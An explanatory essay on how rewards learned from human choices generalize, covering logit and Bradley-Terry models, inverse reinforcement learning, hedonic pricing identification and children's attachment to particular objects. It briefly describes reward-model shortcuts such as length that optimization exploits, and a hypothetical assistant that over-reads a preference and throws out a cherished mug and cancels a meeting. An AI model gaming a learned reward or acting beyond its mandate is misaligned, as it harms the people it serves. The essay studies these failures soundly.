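# The level of abstraction at which learned rewards generalize from human choices

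## One choice and several readings of it

When a person chooses one thing over another, the choice shows which they preferred but not what they preferred about it. They may value that particular object, the kind of object it is, an attribute it shares with other objects (such as its colour or price), or a purpose it serves. A reward function is a rule that gives every option a score, and many AI systems now learn theirs from records of human choices. To score an option that nobody has chosen or refused before, such a system has to use one of these readings, whether or not its designers picked it. The level of abstraction of a reward is how general the valued thing is, ranging from a single object to its kind, its attributes, and a purpose or hidden state behind them. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers all work on parts of this problem under different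 names.

Suppose Ana owns two mugs, one green ceramic and one white glass. She uses one of them for her coffee each morning, and over several months she picks the green one 88 percent of the time. A household assistant logs her choices. Eventually it will have to buy her a mug, pack one for a trip, or decide what to do when the green one chips.

### From a percentage to a number

The usual way to turn such a log into utilities is the logit choice rule:

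$$P(a \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, u(a))}{\sum_{b \in C} \exp(\beta\, u(b))}$$

Here $C$ is the choice set, the options available to Ana. $P(a \mid C)$ is the probability that she takes option $a$ from $C$, $u(a)$ is the utility of $a$ to her, and the sum is over every option $b$ in $C$, including $a$. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes the coefficient $\beta$ as how rational the chooser is. At $\beta = 0$ Ana picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always takes the better option. Choices alone cannot distinguish a large $\beta$ from large utilities, so researchers commonly set $\beta = 1$ and absorb its effect into the scale of the utilities.

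With two mugs the rule shrinks to

$$P(\text{green}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(u_{\text{green}} - u_{\text{white}}))}$$

and solving for the difference gives $\ln(0.88/0.12) = \ln 7.33$, or about 2. Only the difference means anything. Utilities of 2 and 0 give 88 percent, and so do 102 and 100.

The two-option case is also the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which most reward models for chatbots now use. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the model's older form, in which each item has a hidden strength $p$ and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the formula above. Economists arrived at the same rule differently. Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he built it from the work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce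 to predict choices from the attributes of the options, such as their costs.

Choosing the glass mug on 12 percent of mornings need not be a mistake, because in the economists' version the randomness stands for whatever the observer did not record.

### What the 88 percent may be about

The table lists six things Ana may value. Each cell gives the percentage of mornings on which she would take the item at the top of the column over the white glass mug if she cared only about the thing on the left.

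| What Ana values | Her green mug | An exact copy | A white ceramic mug | A steel thermos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This very mug | 88 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mugs of that model | 88 | 88 | 50 | 50 |
| Green things | 88 | 88 | 50 | 50 |
| Ceramic things | 88 | 88 | 88 | 50 |
| Coffee that stays hot | 88 | 88 | 88 | more than 88 |
| A comfortable morning | 88 | depends | depends | depends |

The column for her own mug has the same value in every row, and it is the only column for which the assistant has data. The row on hot coffee assumes that ceramic holds heat better than glass and that the white ceramic mug is as thick as the green one. The bottom row is left open because its values depend on where the comfort comes from. If it comes from the heat of the coffee, the row matches the one above it. If it comes from holding a thing she has held for years, the row matches the top one. Mixtures of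 these readings also fit, since 1 for green plus 1 for ceramic also makes 2. Watching her choose on more mornings would not help the assistant tell the readings apart, because her two mugs differ in all these respects at once.

Very different models can explain the same data equally well. Statisticians know this pattern well, and the *Glossary* of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences lists it as the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film.

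*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a compact way to write down what changes from row to row. It models a person as having a finite set of features, which are the high-level concepts they care about, and a number for how much they like each one. The value of a course of events is the sum of those numbers, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The features can be single steps of the world (this state, this action, that next state), which gives a reward function in the classical sense, or much higher-level things like "coffee still hot at nine". The choice of feature set therefore determines the level of abstraction before anyone estimates the weights.

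Missing evidence about a preference is also ambiguous. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup past a laptop. Keeping a safe distance from the laptop matters, but the person is also busy with the cup's tilt and with obstacles, so the distance is inconsistent. The robot cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether distance was unimportant or the person failed to convey its importance, and current methods assume it was unimportant. Similarly, Ana's log contains nothing about handles, so giving them a weight of zero would be a guess.

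### Reward models, inverse reinforcement learning and unfamiliar cases

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers train on human choices to score options or behaviour. Chatbot developers rely on them: people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their picks, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. In the construction that Lambert describes, engineers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the network to make

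$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

as small as possible on average, where $r$ is the score of an answer and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A pair with equal scores costs 0.69, and a pair in which the chosen answer leads by 2 costs 0.13. On Ana's log, where the glass mug wins 12 mornings in 100, the average is lowest at a lead of about 2 for the green mug.

That formula uses only the two scores, so a network that responds to greenness and one that responds to heat retention can reach exactly the same loss on Ana's mornings. The form of the input may also rule out a reading before training starts. A reward model that sees only photographs must give the mug and a perfect copy the same score whenever the photographs match, so it cannot learn the reading "this very mug". The comparisons are also sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based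 Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model originally served to rate players in games, and that it had been unclear why it should suit language models, where people compare only a small share of the possible answers.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour instead of answers to a comparison. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They began by characterizing all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal, which shows that we should expect more than one to fit.

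Jeon and colleagues treat learning from comparisons and learning from demonstrations as the same kind of inference. A comparison has an explicit choice set of two options, while the choice set in a demonstration is implicit, and the learner assumes that the person picked the best of everything they could have done. That assumption lets the learner infer a lot from little data, but it can be wrong. If the glass mug was in the dishwasher on half of Ana's mornings, a learner that assumes it was on the shelf will overestimate how much she likes the green one.

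A case is out of distribution when it differs in kind from those in a system's training data. The thermos is such a case, whereas another morning with the same two mugs is in distribution. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) distinguishes two ways a learned reward can fail out of distribution. The reward may fit the training data for the wrong reason, as when a robot sees people keep a coffee cup away from a laptop and learns "avoid laptops" when they meant that liquids should stay away from water-sensitive objects. Or the reward may be right for the training cases but give arbitrary scores to new ones, as when a reward learned from packing a paintbrush is applied to a lump of molding clay.

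Training a system against a learned reward can itself create unfamiliar cases, because it changes the outputs the reward has to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a reward-model generalization gap as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it does on the outputs of the system optimized against it. Its example of a shortcut is length, which a reward model may pick up as a predictor of preference. Optimization then favours answers longer than any the labellers compared. Ordinary testing can miss such failures. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that strong models trained on preference labels from weaker models can look successful on matched test data but fail to transfer to other preference datasets.

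De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this general difficulty the value generalization problem. People care about far more outcomes than their behaviour can ever show, so a learner has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a preference he has never had occasion to act on. A learner could perfectly match every preference a person has revealed and still assign any value to having the scorpion there.

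He distinguishes this from underdetermination, where one action has several explanations. For example, if Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Knowing that Ben hates anchovies would help explain why he took the can, but it wouldn't help with the question about scorpions. Ana's case combines the two problems, because several readings explain her mornings and the difference between them matters only once the thermos arrives.

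### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The level at which Ana values things is a fact about her psychology. Evidence about it could come from outside the log, for instance from how she reacts when the mug breaks.

An engineer can find out at what level a trained reward generalizes by testing it on the thermos, without knowing anything about Ana. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that trained agents have roughly coherent preferences even among goals outside their training. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) test how nine language models generalize from choices. They give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to practise family medicine, so the patient may want either explanations or a family doctor. In the benchmark, a model reads a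 series of choices in which a value such as avoiding harm always comes with a surface feature such as formal language. It then predicts a choice between one option with the value and another with the surface feature. On average, the models followed the value only 30 percent of the time.

The 30 percent figure shows how the models tend to generalize, but it cannot settle at what level a reward ought to generalize. Counting it as a failure requires the further premise that the user cared about the value, which the past choices, by design, cannot establish. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue for that premise on the ground that deep values are what people want to want on reflection. But even full knowledge of someone's psychology may not settle the question. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it is harmless, and asks whether an AI should help with what the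 smoker wants or with what they would want if they knew better. Ana's choice may likewise rest on a false belief about ceramic and heat.

### Four positions and what hangs on them

On what people's choices express, there are four main positions.

- People value attributes, and an object is worth to them what its attributes are worth together.
- People value particular things, so a perfect copy can be worth less to them than the original.
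- People value purposes and hidden states, and care about attributes as means to these or as signs of them.
- People have no fixed level, and what they value depends on how and when someone asks them to choose.

A learner that interprets Ana's choice too narrowly is of little use when circumstances change. If her mug breaks, the assistant has no basis for preferring an identical one to the white glass. Similarly, Amin and colleagues' robot will leave the clay behind if it has learned "pack paintbrush" when its owner meant "pack art supplies".

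Reading a choice too broadly does a different kind of harm. An assistant that infers that Ana wants a comfortable morning could throw out the mug her father gave her, replace it with a thermos and cancel her nine o'clock meeting, scoring highly at each step. She can reverse some of these actions but not others, which is one reason the two errors are rarely equally harmful.

A reading of a choice can be too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. "Avoid laptops" is too narrow because the robot will still carry coffee over a phone, and too broad because it will steer a dry sponge around a laptop for no reason. Moving up a level, to the purpose behind a choice, can still leave more than one reading. Amin and colleagues note that a paintbrush belongs with clay and a sketchbook under "pack art supplies", but with watercolours and an easel under "set aside painting supplies". A single paintbrush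 in a bag fits either purpose.

How much this matters depends on what the system can do. A music recommender needs to be right about the next song, and de Font-Reaulx grants that statistics over many listeners work well for that. The more outcomes a system can bring about, the more of them it has to value correctly, including unprecedented catastrophes, for which there are no past choices to learn from.

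## The case that people value attributes

LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Lancaster's (1966) Characteristics Model* introduces the view that people value goods only for their attributes. Its example is orange juice, which someone might buy for its vitamin C, sweetness, tartness and energy. If the orange juice is sold out, the shopper may well take grapefruit juice, which has similar nutrients and is a bit less sweet. The attribute view explains this substitution by what the two juices have in common. If people instead valued each good for itself, the shopper's liking for grapefruit juice would be a further fact, unrelated to their liking for orange juice.

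### Goods as bundles

The economist Kelvin Lancaster turned the idea into a theory in 1966. *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976), a reprint of the original paper, assumes that goods have several characteristics in fixed proportions and that the consumer's preferences apply to the characteristics, not the goods. Older theory classed any two goods only as the same or different. According to one reader's notes on the paper, Scrapbox's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory*, it therefore treated butter and margarine as no more alike than shoes and boats, and nobody could say whether a red Chevrolet and a grey one were the same good.

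In the simplest version of the theory,

$$z = Bx, \qquad \text{and the person maximizes } U(z) \text{ subject to } p \cdot x \le m$$

Here $x$ lists how much of each good a person buys, $p$ lists the prices and $m$ is the budget. The table $B$ has a row for each attribute and a column for each good, and each entry is the amount of that attribute in one unit of that good, so $z$ lists the total amount of each attribute in what the person buys. $B$ is the same for everybody, and only $U$ depends on a person's tastes.

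LibreTexts gives a made-up example with apples. A Red Delicious has 1 unit of crispness and 2 of sweetness, a Golden Delicious has 2 and 1, and both cost \$6. A shopper with \$30 can buy five of either kind, or split the money evenly and get 7.5 units of each attribute. A grower then introduces the Fuji, which has 2 units of both. At \$10 it fails, because \$30 buys only three Fujis, which provide 6 units of each attribute. At \$8 it ties with the mixed basket, and at \$7 the same \$30 buys about 8.6 units of each.

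Suppose also that the shopper's utility is a weighted sum of crispness and sweetness. Comparing utility per dollar shows that at \$7 she will switch to Fujis if her weight on crispness is between 0.4 and 2.5 times her weight on sweetness. Outside that range she stays with one of the old apples. Anyone who knows her weights can predict whether she will switch before Fujis go on sale.

The theory also implies that if two goods have identical columns in $B$, nobody can prefer one to the other, because replacing one with the other leaves $z$ unchanged. Ana, from the first section, would have no reason to prefer her green mug to an exact copy.

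### From attributes to choice probabilities

Lancaster's shopper always buys the best basket, whereas real choices vary. Daniel McFadden's version keeps the logit choice rule, under which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility, and computes that utility from the option's attributes:

$$u(j) = w \cdot z_j$$

Now $z_j$ is the list of attributes of option $j$, and $w$ is a list of weights, one per attribute. The product $w \cdot z_j$ multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds the results. This is the conditional logit model, a name McFadden used in the title of a 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*.

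*Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), a later survey, describes two possible sources of the randomness. Either one person's utilities fluctuate from occasion to occasion, or the researcher draws different people from a population in which each has fixed tastes. The two explanations are formally equivalent. If the random part of utility is independent across options and has the bell-like distribution now usually called type-1 extreme value, the logit formula gives the choice probabilities exactly.

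*Empirical Models of Demand and Supply in Differentiated Products Industries* (Gandhi and Nevo, 2021) gives two reasons economists like this model. One is that it has fewer parameters to estimate. If an analyst instead writes a separate demand equation for each of $J$ goods and lets every price affect every quantity, even the simplest linear version has $J^2$ price effects, or 10,000 for a hundred breakfast cereals. Restrictions from economic theory reduce the number, but it still grows with $J^2$. With attributes, the analyst estimates one weight each for sugar, fibre, price and so on, and adding another cereal doesn't add any weights.

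The other reason is that a new good needs no new parameters. Suppose mug buyers put a weight of 0.05 on each minute that coffee stays hot and −0.1 on each dollar. A \$10 mug that keeps coffee hot for 20 minutes has utility 0, and so does a \$15 mug that keeps it hot for 30 minutes, so each takes half the sales. If a maker plans a \$15 mug that keeps coffee hot for 40 minutes, its utility is 0.5, and the formula gives it 45 percent of sales and each of the others 27 percent. McFadden had this use in mind from the start. He recalls in Access Magazine that he looked for an entirely new mode of travel to test the method on and found one in BART, the San Francisco rail system then under construction. Gandhi and Nevo say more cautiously that the method predicts demand for new goods "to some degree", depending on how much of demand comes from things the analyst did not record.

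The plain logit model has a well-known problem that can be mistaken for a problem with the attribute view. In an example from McFadden's survey, people choosing between a pony and a bicycle split evenly, and then they are offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour. We would expect half to still choose the pony and the rest to divide between the two bicycles. The logit formula instead gives each option a third, because all three have the same utility and the formula ignores how similar the options are.

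The trouble comes from assuming that everyone has the same weights. If half the population puts a weight of +5 on "is an animal" and the other half puts −5, the average of the two logit formulas gives the pony 50 percent against one bicycle and 49.5 percent against two. The similarity of the bicycles now matters, because people who dislike one for being a machine dislike the other for the same reason. Gandhi and Nevo describe models in which the weights depend on age, income and an unobserved personal component as the standard approach in their field. The pony case is therefore evidence against using a single set of weights for everyone, but it doesn't refute the view that people value attributes.

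### Rewards that are linear in features

Early inverse reinforcement learning commonly used a reward of the form $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, in which $\phi(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the state $s$ of the world. This is the same model. To see why, add up the reward over a whole course of events, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t) = w \cdot \sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t) = w \cdot z$$

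The sum $z$ is the discounted total of each feature over the course of events. It equals $Bx$, where $x$ lists the discounted number of visits to each state and each column of $B$ lists one state's features. States correspond to goods in Lancaster's model, and features to characteristics. If the demonstrator's choices have logit noise, McFadden's formula gives the probability of each course of events, with whole courses of events as the options.

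A robot carrying coffee can take two paths past a laptop. One takes 10 seconds, 3 of them close to the laptop, and the other takes 14 seconds and stays clear of it. With weights of −0.1 per second and an additional −1 per second near the laptop, and no discounting, the paths score −4 and −1.4. A logit demonstrator would take the longer path 93 percent of the time. The robot can apply the same two weights in a room it has never entered, as the economist does with the unsold mug.

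Linearity only adds a restriction to Lancaster's model. Lancaster let $U$ curve, so a tenth unit of sweetness could be worth less than the first, while under a linear reward every unit is worth the same. Engineers can recover some of the curvature by adding the square or logarithm of a feature to the list of features.

The last layer of a chatbot's reward model is also a weighted sum of features, with the network's internal numbers as the features. But training produces these features as well as the weights, and nobody writes down what the features mean.

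### What a price reveals

The prices of whole goods carry information about what buyers would pay for attributes such as sweetness or floor space, which are not sold separately. A hedonic price function $p(z)$ gives the market price of a good as a function of its attributes. In 1974 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how such a function arises and what it reveals about buyers. *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models* (Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim, 2003) sets out his theory for jobs and wages, and the theory works the same way for houses.

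Take a town in which houses differ only in floor area $z$, measured in square metres, and sell for

$$p(z) = 100 + 0.01 z^2$$

thousand dollars. Carla buys a house of 100 square metres for \$200,000. Her bid curve gives the most she would pay for a house of each size while remaining exactly as well off as she is with this one. The builder who sold it has an offer curve, the least he would accept for each size while making the same profit. The table shows the curves around the size she bought, in thousands of dollars, with two versions of Carla's tastes.

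| Floor area | Builder's offer | Market price | Carla's bid, version 1 | Carla's bid, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 172 | 164 | 156 | 148 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 120 | 252 | 244 | 236 | 228 |

Carla's bid cannot be above the market price at any size. If it were, she could buy that size for less than it is worth to her, and she would have chosen it over 100 square metres. By the same reasoning, the builder's offer cannot be below the price at any size. The bid, offer and price curves meet at 100 square metres without crossing, and smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope at that point. The slope of the price function is $p'(z) = 0.02z$, which is 2 at 100 square metres. One more square metre is therefore worth \$2,000 to Carla and would cost the builder \$2,000 to build.

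This is a strong result for so little data. Nobody has to ask Carla anything, and the method works for every buyer in town. Dev, who bought 150 square metres, values one more at \$3,000.

It is also only one number per buyer. In version 1 the value to Carla of an extra square metre, in thousands of dollars, is $4 - 0.02z$, and in version 2 it is $8 - 0.06z$. Both equal 2 at the size she bought. Suppose the town lets her add 20 square metres for \$30,000. The extra space is worth \$36,000 to her in version 1, so she should build, but only \$28,000 in version 2, so she should not. Her purchase is consistent with both versions, so it can't settle whether she should build. Reading a price function as a taste can also mislead. Carla's and Dev's figures together suggest that people value an extra metre more when they have more space, but in both versions Carla values it less.

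### The dispute over the second step

Rosen proposed to recover the whole curve in two steps. The analyst first estimates $p(z)$ from sales and computes the slope each buyer faced. The analyst then treats those slopes as data and relates them to the size each buyer chose and to traits such as income, hoping to learn how marginal value changes with size.

James Brown and Harvey Rosen (a different Rosen) raised an objection in 1982, which Ekeland and colleagues summarize. If the slope of the price function is a straight line in $z$, the second step only reproduces the slope found in the first. In Carla's town the slope is exactly $0.02z$ for every buyer, so regressing it on size and income gives a coefficient of 0.02 on size and zero on income, whatever the buyers' tastes are. The true figure on size for Carla is −0.02 or −0.06.

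More sales data would not distinguish the two versions. Suppose sizes bought follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Buyers like Carla in version 1 produce this pattern if the first number in their valuation (Carla's 4) varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.8. Buyers like those in version 2 produce the same pattern at the same prices if that number averages 8 with a standard deviation of 1.6. Builders' costs can differ between the two towns in a matching way. The same sales therefore fit both buyers who vary little and whose valuations fall slowly, and buyers who vary twice as much and whose valuations fall faster.

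Brown and Rosen also objected that people with a strong taste for space buy large houses, so size is correlated with a taste the analyst cannot observe. The usual remedy is to find something that shifts the size bought but is unrelated to the buyer's taste. Builders' costs fail this condition because buyers choose their builders. Those who want more space go to builders who provide it cheaply, so a builder's traits are correlated with the buyer's tastes.

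Ekeland and colleagues reply that a straight-line slope of the price function is a special case, which comes from a model Jan Tinbergen published in 1956. The model assumes that valuations and costs are quadratic, that the variation among buyers and among sellers is exactly normal, and that everybody trades. It also has odd results, in which some people trade negative amounts of the attribute or face negative marginal prices. When the three economists replaced each normal distribution with a 90-10 mixture of two normals and computed the new equilibrium, the slope was no longer a straight line.

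They then prove that this is what to expect. In equilibrium, the curvature of the price function is a weighted average of the curvature of buyers' valuations and that of sellers' costs, with weights that depend on how varied each side is. If all buyers were alike, the price function would trace their common bid curve. When both sides vary, it normally matches neither buyers' valuations nor sellers' costs. Their first theorem makes "normally" precise by showing that the property is generic, which roughly means that any model without it has models with it arbitrarily close by, just as every fraction has irrational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

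Ekeland and colleagues show how a bend in the price function helps. They assume that a buyer's marginal value is the sum of a curve in $z$ that everyone shares, a term for observed traits, and an unobserved personal term. At the size bought, this sum equals the slope of the price. How size varies with traits such as income then determines the shape of the gap between the price slope and the shared curve, but only up to a scale factor $K$ and an additive constant. In Carla's town, $K$ is 0.04 in version 1 and 0.08 in version 2. An additional 20 square metres are worth $44 - 200K$ thousand dollars to her, so valuing her extension requires knowing $K$.

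If the slope of the price function has a bend, and the analyst knows that the shared curve is a straight line, any bend in the gap must come from the price. Comparing the sizes of the two bends gives $K$. The second theorem extends this to any shared curve built from a finite list of known functions, such as polynomials up to a fixed degree.

The reply works, but it depends on several assumptions. Without that list of functions, data from one market leave $K$ unknown even when the price function bends. Profit records can supply the missing scale for sellers, but there are no such records of buyers' utility. The argument also needs unobserved taste to be statistically independent of the observed traits, though in the version with a finite list it is enough that its average does not vary with them. Prices must be smooth, and buyers must not bunch at a single size. If the slope of the price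 function is almost straight, the theorem still applies, but the bend may be too slight to measure in any real set of sales. One market can therefore be enough, contrary to Brown and Rosen, but they were right that the answer depends on assumptions about the form of people's tastes.

### Different curves and several attributes

The assumption of a shared curve is also psychologically doubtful. It allows Carla to want more space than Dev, but requires her interest in additional space to decline at the same rate as his. Heckman, Matzkin and Nesheim (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Nonadditive Hedonic Models*, drop this assumption. They point out that it can be tested, because it implies that the relative effect of two traits, such as education and experience, is the same for people who choose a little of the attribute and people who choose a lot.

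Without it, data from one market do not determine marginal value. A buyer with given traits and tastes chooses one size at the going prices, so the data never show what the same buyer would pay for an extra square metre at any other size. The choice only gives bounds. Carla could have bought 80 square metres and saved \$36,000, so the last 20 are worth at least that much to her. She could have bought 120 for \$44,000 more, so the next 20 are worth at most that much. The \$30,000 extension is below this upper bound, so the bounds do not settle whether it is worth the price to her.

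Heckman and colleagues offer two ways to go further. The analyst can assume that size and some observed trait, such as family size, affect marginal value only through a known combination of the two, or can look at a second town with different prices. If tastes are distributed in the same way in both towns and Carla is at the median of households like hers, her counterpart in the second town is the median household there. Suppose the slope of the price function there is only $0.01z$. A counterpart with version 1 tastes buys 133 square metres and one with version 2 tastes buys 114, so the analyst can tell the two versions apart from the sales records.

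All of this assumes a single attribute, or several that combine into one index of quality that everyone shares. But buyers differ in how much quiet they would give up for a larger kitchen. *Identification of Hedonic Equilibrium and Nonseparable Simultaneous Equations* (Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to several attributes in one market. In its main case, a buyer's unobserved tastes are one number per attribute, such as one for space and another for quiet. The paper imposes a "twist condition", under which two buyers with the same observed traits but different unobserved tastes never place the same marginal values on all the attributes of the same house. Buyers with the same observed traits who choose the same house must then also have the same unobserved tastes, and the slopes of the price function reveal the rest of their marginal valuation.

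The drawback is that the analyst must assume in advance both how unobserved tastes enter utility and how they are distributed across people. In Carla's town, this means assuming a standard deviation of 0.8 or 1.6, and so choosing between version 1 and version 2. Chernozhukov and colleagues call this a strong assumption but consider it unavoidable for their method in a single market. They also have reservations about the alternatives. Comparing towns works only if people do not shop across the boundary and tastes are the same on both sides, but tastes may differ because people who love space may move to where it is cheap.

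A system that learns from comparisons is better placed than an economist with sales records to find out how a person values attributes, since it can offer one person many pairs of options and vary the attributes itself. It can offer Carla a choice between 80 square metres and 120, but it still needs a way to identify which attributes to vary.

### The list of attributes

Every result so far takes the list of attributes as given. Lancaster's model requires measurable attributes. LibreTexts notes that a car's horsepower is easy to measure, while the smoothness of its ride is harder, and buyers rely on ratings or a test drive to judge it. Ekeland and colleagues set missing attributes aside as a separate problem. Gandhi and Nevo give each product an unobserved quality term and call it essential for explaining real market shares.

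An incomplete list of attributes introduces systematic error as well as noise. LibreTexts describes a butcher who considers vacuum packing to keep steaks fresh for longer. An analyst could estimate what shoppers pay for an extra day of freshness, but the packing also turns the meat purplish, and shoppers may pay less for it on balance. An analyst who left colour off the list would recommend vacuum packing. A reward function without a feature for colour would likewise overvalue every vacuum-packed steak.

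Adding attributes to the list can improve the fit, but only up to a point is it useful. If every good has its own attribute, "being this good", then $B$ is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $z$ equals $x$, and Lancaster's theory reduces to the one it replaced. The model can then fit any pattern of choices among existing goods, but it has as many weights as goods and can't predict choices involving a new one. Both advantages that economists claim for attributes require a list that is short compared with the list of goods, and attributes that several goods can share. If Ana refuses to swap her mug for a perfect copy, an analyst can make the model fit by adding the attribute "is the mug her father gave her", but only one mug has that attribute.

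## The case that people value particular things

Lancaster's theory implies that nobody can prefer an object to a perfect copy of it. Yet many people seem to have that preference about wedding rings, childhood toys and, above all, other people. If we take these cases at face value, people often value a particular, meaning one individual object or person as distinct from anything exactly like it. Everyday examples don't settle the matter, because the copies are imperfect. A replacement ring may weigh slightly less, and a new teddy bear smells of the shop. A proper test needs a copy that the owner believes is perfect.

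### The copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) used a conjuring trick to show children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that could apparently copy any object. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* describes the machine as a conjurer's cabinet, into which an accomplice slipped replicas from behind a screen.

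The first study compared attachment objects, such as the soft toy a child takes to bed every night, with other toys the children liked. A quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy their attachment object. Most of those who agreed wanted the original back. They showed no such preference with ordinary toys, so a general distrust of the machine cannot explain the result.

A more specific distrust might explain why a child prefers the original blanket to a machine's copy. The child may want an attribute of the blanket, such as its smell, and doubt that the machine can copy it. A child who knows that smell has more to lose from a copy that is slightly off. *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* (Gelman and Echelbarger, 2019) quotes a parenting website that advises buying an identical spare early and switching the two regularly, because otherwise the spare won't smell or feel the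 same.

The second study is harder to explain that way. Hood and Bloom put a metal goblet in the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was made of silver or that it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but that the Queen's goblet was worth more than any copy. No child had a history with the goblet, and only the story about it differed. Children who trusted the machine to copy silver had little reason to think it would fail on the Queen's goblet.

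Mattos (2022), in *Representing individual properties throughout development*, reviews an experiment by Gelman and Davidson in which three-year-olds chose between an old-looking toy and a new-looking version of it. They preferred the old one if it was their attachment toy and tended to take the new one if it was not. The children apparently saw wear as a drawback but accepted it to keep a particular toy.

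Mattos also points out that ownership cannot be the whole explanation, since the children owned the ordinary toys too. Simply having a past with a toy cannot be the whole explanation either, because a child has a past with all of their toys. Gelman and Davidson found that children were more attached to toys they slept with, but sleeping with a toy may be a cause of the attachment or a result of it.

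### Moon rocks and a president's sweater

A child who wants her own blanket back is attached to it, whereas a child who prices the Queen's goblet is judging what it is worth, perhaps to other people. In *Developmental Changes in Judgments of Authentic Objects*, Frazier and Gelman (2009) separated the two by showing 112 children and 119 college students pairs of photographs. One object in each pair was authentic, meaning it had a real link to a notable person, event or origin. They asked which object belonged in a museum and which the participant would want to have. Preschoolers already chose objects with famous associations for the museum. Kindergartners added original creations, and fourth-graders added objects with personal associations. At every age, however, whether an object was authentic was separate from whether participants wanted it.

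Adults tend to want authentic objects. Frazier and colleagues surveyed 244 students in Britain and the United States for *Picasso Paintings, Moon Rocks, and Hand-Written Beatles Lyrics* (2009). The students rated authentic items as more valuable than matched ordinary ones and more desirable to keep and to touch. Those who had had an attachment object as children gave authentic items higher values. This correlation suggests a connection between childhood attachment to an object and valuing authentic objects as an adult, but it cannot show that one leads to the other.

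In *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues gave 241 adults in the United States and India a version of the copying machine. They asked participants to imagine that physicists had built a device that makes exact copies, and then to value an original and its duplicate. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and average three answers: an estimated price, how much the person would like to own the item, and whether it belongs in a museum.

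| Item | US, original | US, duplicate | India, original | India, duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

The original scored higher than the duplicate in every comparison, and only the gap for the sweater in India was small enough to be due to chance. If people valued only an object's present qualities, the two scores would be equal. But the duplicates kept between 36 and 82 percent of the original's score, far too much if people valued only the particular object. These respondents apparently valued both an object's qualities and its history.

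The gap between original and duplicate was larger among Americans than Indians for the painting and the sweater. For the bone and the rock, the difference between the two countries was small enough to be due to chance. Gjersoe and colleagues attribute this pattern to individualism, which they think makes people care more about objects connected to a unique person. When they repeated the study with 609 people and replaced Kennedy with each person's favourite living celebrity, Indian respondents also valued the original sweater above the copy, though the gap was still larger in the United States.

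These numbers are weaker evidence of attachment than a child's refusal to hand over a blanket. Someone with no feelings about Kennedy may know that collectors pay for his clothes, and anyone may expect a duplicate to be worth less because the machine that made it can make a thousand more.

### Why an equally good replacement may not do

Mattos uses two pens to distinguish rarity from particularity. One is a \$2,400 rollerball, the only one of its model in town. It is special because of its kind, so a second one would be just as special. The other is a cheap ballpoint with which someone you love drew a heart in their first message to you. Shops are full of pens like it, but no other pen was used to draw that heart. Philosophers would say that the ballpoint is qualitatively identical to the others, because it has the same properties, but not numerically identical to any, because it is a different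 object.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen built a general argument on this distinction in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). Suppose destroying a good statue would let a sculptor make a slightly better one from the same material. If all that mattered were how much value the world contains, we should go ahead. Cohen thought most of us would have a reason not to, because we value the statue itself and not just the amount of value it carries. He allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason.

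Cohen distinguished valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is, as anyone can value a great painting, from valuing it for its special relation to oneself. His example of personal value was a pencil eraser he had used for decades and would not have wanted to swap for a new one.

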